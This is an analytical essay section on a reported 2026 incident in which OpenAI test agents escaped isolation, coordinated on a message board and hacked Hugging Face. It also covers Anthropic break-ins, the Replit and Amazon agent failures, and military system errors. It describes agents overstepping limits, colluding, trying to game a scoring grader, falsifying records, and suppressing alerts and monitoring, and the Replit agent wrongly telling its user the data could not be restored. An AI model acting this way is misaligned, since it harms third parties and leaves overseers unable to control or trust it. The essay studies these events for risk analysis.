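OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company, with access to about 1,300 agents' records and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

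The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. It used fewer safeguards than in its public products to find out what the models could do. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026) estimates, in a shorter version under the same title, that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of it.

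Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them got round the separation and set up a message board, which about 1,200 agents had used by 13 July. Some agents assigned work to others. When a few found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds more stopped what they were doing and joined in. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already used the board for several hours took part.

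Agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that held back because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it now had permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

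The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models and data. Nothing published so far suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion, the threshold for loss of control on Stix and colleagues' scale.

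### The motive

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked and then trick it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected the software to check how they had got it. Early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, which the agents hardly needed.

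OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers, though it agrees that most agents already had the flag. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score and failed. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found the flag.

Impossible tasks made this behaviour much more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and those allowed the most reasoning were the most involved. A company that tells an agent to finish a job no matter what, and gives it plenty of time, could create similar conditions by accident.

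The agents also tampered with records of their own actions. At least 96 of the records the investigators examined, or about 7 per cent, contained false entries, all of them small tests. Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring software. That is somewhat reassuring, but false entries still mislead people who read the records.

This incident supports Barak's view that current models fail in ways connected to their assigned task, since the agents were pursuing a test score. His confidence that people can use one AI system to monitor another seems less justified. The agents were not monitors, but hundreds of them cooperated without instructions to do so, including some that had first recognised the attack as wrong.

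### A week without noticing

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. The company had also missed earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another during training and reached the internet | One team noticed, but the people who handled the July outage did not grasp what it meant |
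| 4–8 July | Caused an outage in an internal service | Repaired the service, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Rebuilt the board and attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Read Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in and asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | Received a security alert and began stopping the tests |
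| 20–21 July | | Traced the break-in to its own agents and announced it |

OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time, but nobody at the company knew of a reason to. In the loop that Chin and colleagues describe, OpenAI could still intervene but had failed at sensing.

OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of trouble and used it on many other projects, but not on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the software would catch something new.

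The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read them. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied for free. The third premise of the civilian argument, that human oversight decreases as AI does more, therefore applied here to an AI company and even to the people investigating it.

### OpenAI's response

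OpenAI restricted access to the research model and paused part of the training of its newest models. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company calls the delays to its research significant. A developer can evidently take authority back from its agents, at least for a few weeks and after public embarrassment.

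Keeping control afterwards has been harder. Less than a day after the repair in early July, the agents had a new message board. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI found this problem itself, but it is more serious than most because the company relies on monitoring to know when to stop its agents.

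### The lawsuit and the European inquiries

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and withholding information about other incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

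That figure is an allegation and may cover anything from a serious attack to an agent that opened the wrong file. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The company says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state.

Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, but it could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer. California's other demands may matter more. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Separately, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency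 From OpenAI* that 15 states were seeking answers from the company.

The European Commission has so far only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent the requests in October and was still assessing the replies in early December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal investigations could begin in December or January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, or about $390 million for OpenAI based on its 2025 revenue.

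The Act exempts research, however, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some legal experts doubt it. If the exemption applies, European law regulates AI models least when developers run them with the fewest safeguards.

### Other incidents at AI companies

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a mistake in Anthropic's test setup. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). Anthropic paused AI training and tightened its security, according to OECD's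 *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

These break-ins, which took place between April and July 2026, might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not come forward first. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Most were presumably much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face.

### Commercial failures

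In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically and promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

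Amazon had a similar failure in December 2025. According to the *Financial Times*, engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem, and it deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on. Customers in part of mainland China could not use a tool for tracking their spending for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee whose account had more permissions than it should have had, rather than the AI, but it began requiring a second person to review such access to live systems.

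Both companies restricted one thing an agent could do and kept using it. This fits the civilian account's prediction that organisations will repair the AI and carry on. California went further and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. None of the three cases shows what people would do if they depended on the AI, because Lemkin could have hired a programmer, Amazon has thousands of them, and Waymo's passengers had other ways to travel.

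Amazon's explanation also shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. If a company gives an agent access to a live system and the agent deletes it, the company can accurately call this human error. But companies that delegate more work to agents will have more opportunities to make that error.

### Armed forces

Failures of military systems fall into three groups, which news reports often confuse:

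- *Operator error*: a person misreads or misuses a system that works. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending.
- *Machine error*: the system breaks down or gets something wrong. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.
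- *Acting outside orders*: the system works but does something its operators have ruled out, as OpenAI's agents did.

Most recent cases combine faulty software or information with human error. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a test of the US Navy's drone boats off California, one boat stalled and another ran into it. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human mistakes, and the Pentagon paused a contract with one of the software suppliers. Errors in AI-assisted targeting, such as the strike on the school in Minab, also involved faulty information and people who did not catch it.

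There appears to be no public case of a military AI system acting outside its orders. The best-known story of one is false. In 2023, an American air force colonel seemed to describe a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for getting in its way. He later said he had misspoken and that the air force had never run such a simulation.

One reason may be that most AI in weapons is narrow, while the general models that help plan attacks usually only make recommendations. If one of those models ignored its instructions on a classified network, outsiders would probably not hear about it.

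### Counting incidents

The number of public reports depends heavily on how often each sector discloses its failures. Suppose half of all commercial failures become public but only one in twenty military failures does. Twenty failures in each sector would then lead to about ten commercial reports and one military report. Someone who compared only the reports would think failures were ten times as common in the commercial sector.

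These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If one military case in five became public, a single report would imply five cases instead of twenty. Even if there were twenty military cases, each with a one-in-twenty chance of becoming public, there would be a 36 per cent chance that none did. The lack of a public case of military AI acting outside its orders is therefore weak evidence that it has never happened.

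The commercial rate may also be far below half. Few of the customer-facing failures that companies reported in VentureBeat's August survey have made the news. It took a state investigation to produce the figure of more than 80 at OpenAI.

Incident databases don't solve this problem, because most of their entries come from news reports. They can also list the same event more than once. The OECD has separate entries from July and September for Anthropic's break-ins, with AI-written summaries. The break-ins count as one incident if one counts announcements, two if one counts entries, and three if one counts victims.

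Databases may also include failures that AI did not cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI, but the Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. The clearest connection to AI was indirect, as the director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to work on fixing security flaws that AI had found. That was not a loss of control, because people were making the changes.

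### The two pathways and the AI companies

The recorded failures are weak evidence about whether the civilian or the military pathway is more likely. The commercial failures were small and easy to reverse, and the military ones that outsiders know about involved ordinary faults and human mistakes. Armed forces keep so much secret that the public record would probably look about the same whichever pathway were more likely.

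The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence for the view that humans will first lose control inside AI companies. These companies have the most capable models, run them in the largest numbers, and sometimes remove safeguards to test them. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when tested with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Ordinary customers are therefore much safer than the July tests alone suggest. An armed force that asked for a model with fewer safeguards might lose some of that protection.

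A likelihood ratio of about 2 for this view over either pathway seems reasonable. It shouldn't be much higher, because hardly anyone except AI companies tells tens of thousands of agents to hack software and then publishes the results. The first large incident of this kind would probably have come from an AI company even if control were eventually more likely to fail in a bank or an army.

The aftermath also differed from *AI 2027*, in which fear of a Chinese rival keeps Agent-4 in use despite the warning signs. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training. But they had made the incidents public, and there was no sign that a rival was about to overtake them. A company that found a similar problem in secret while its rival was catching up would have much more reason to carry on.

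One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The agents in July left tens of thousands of messages and wrote out their reasoning in readable language. More capable agents may leave less evidence, so a year without another such incident would be reassuring only if companies could show that they would have noticed one.
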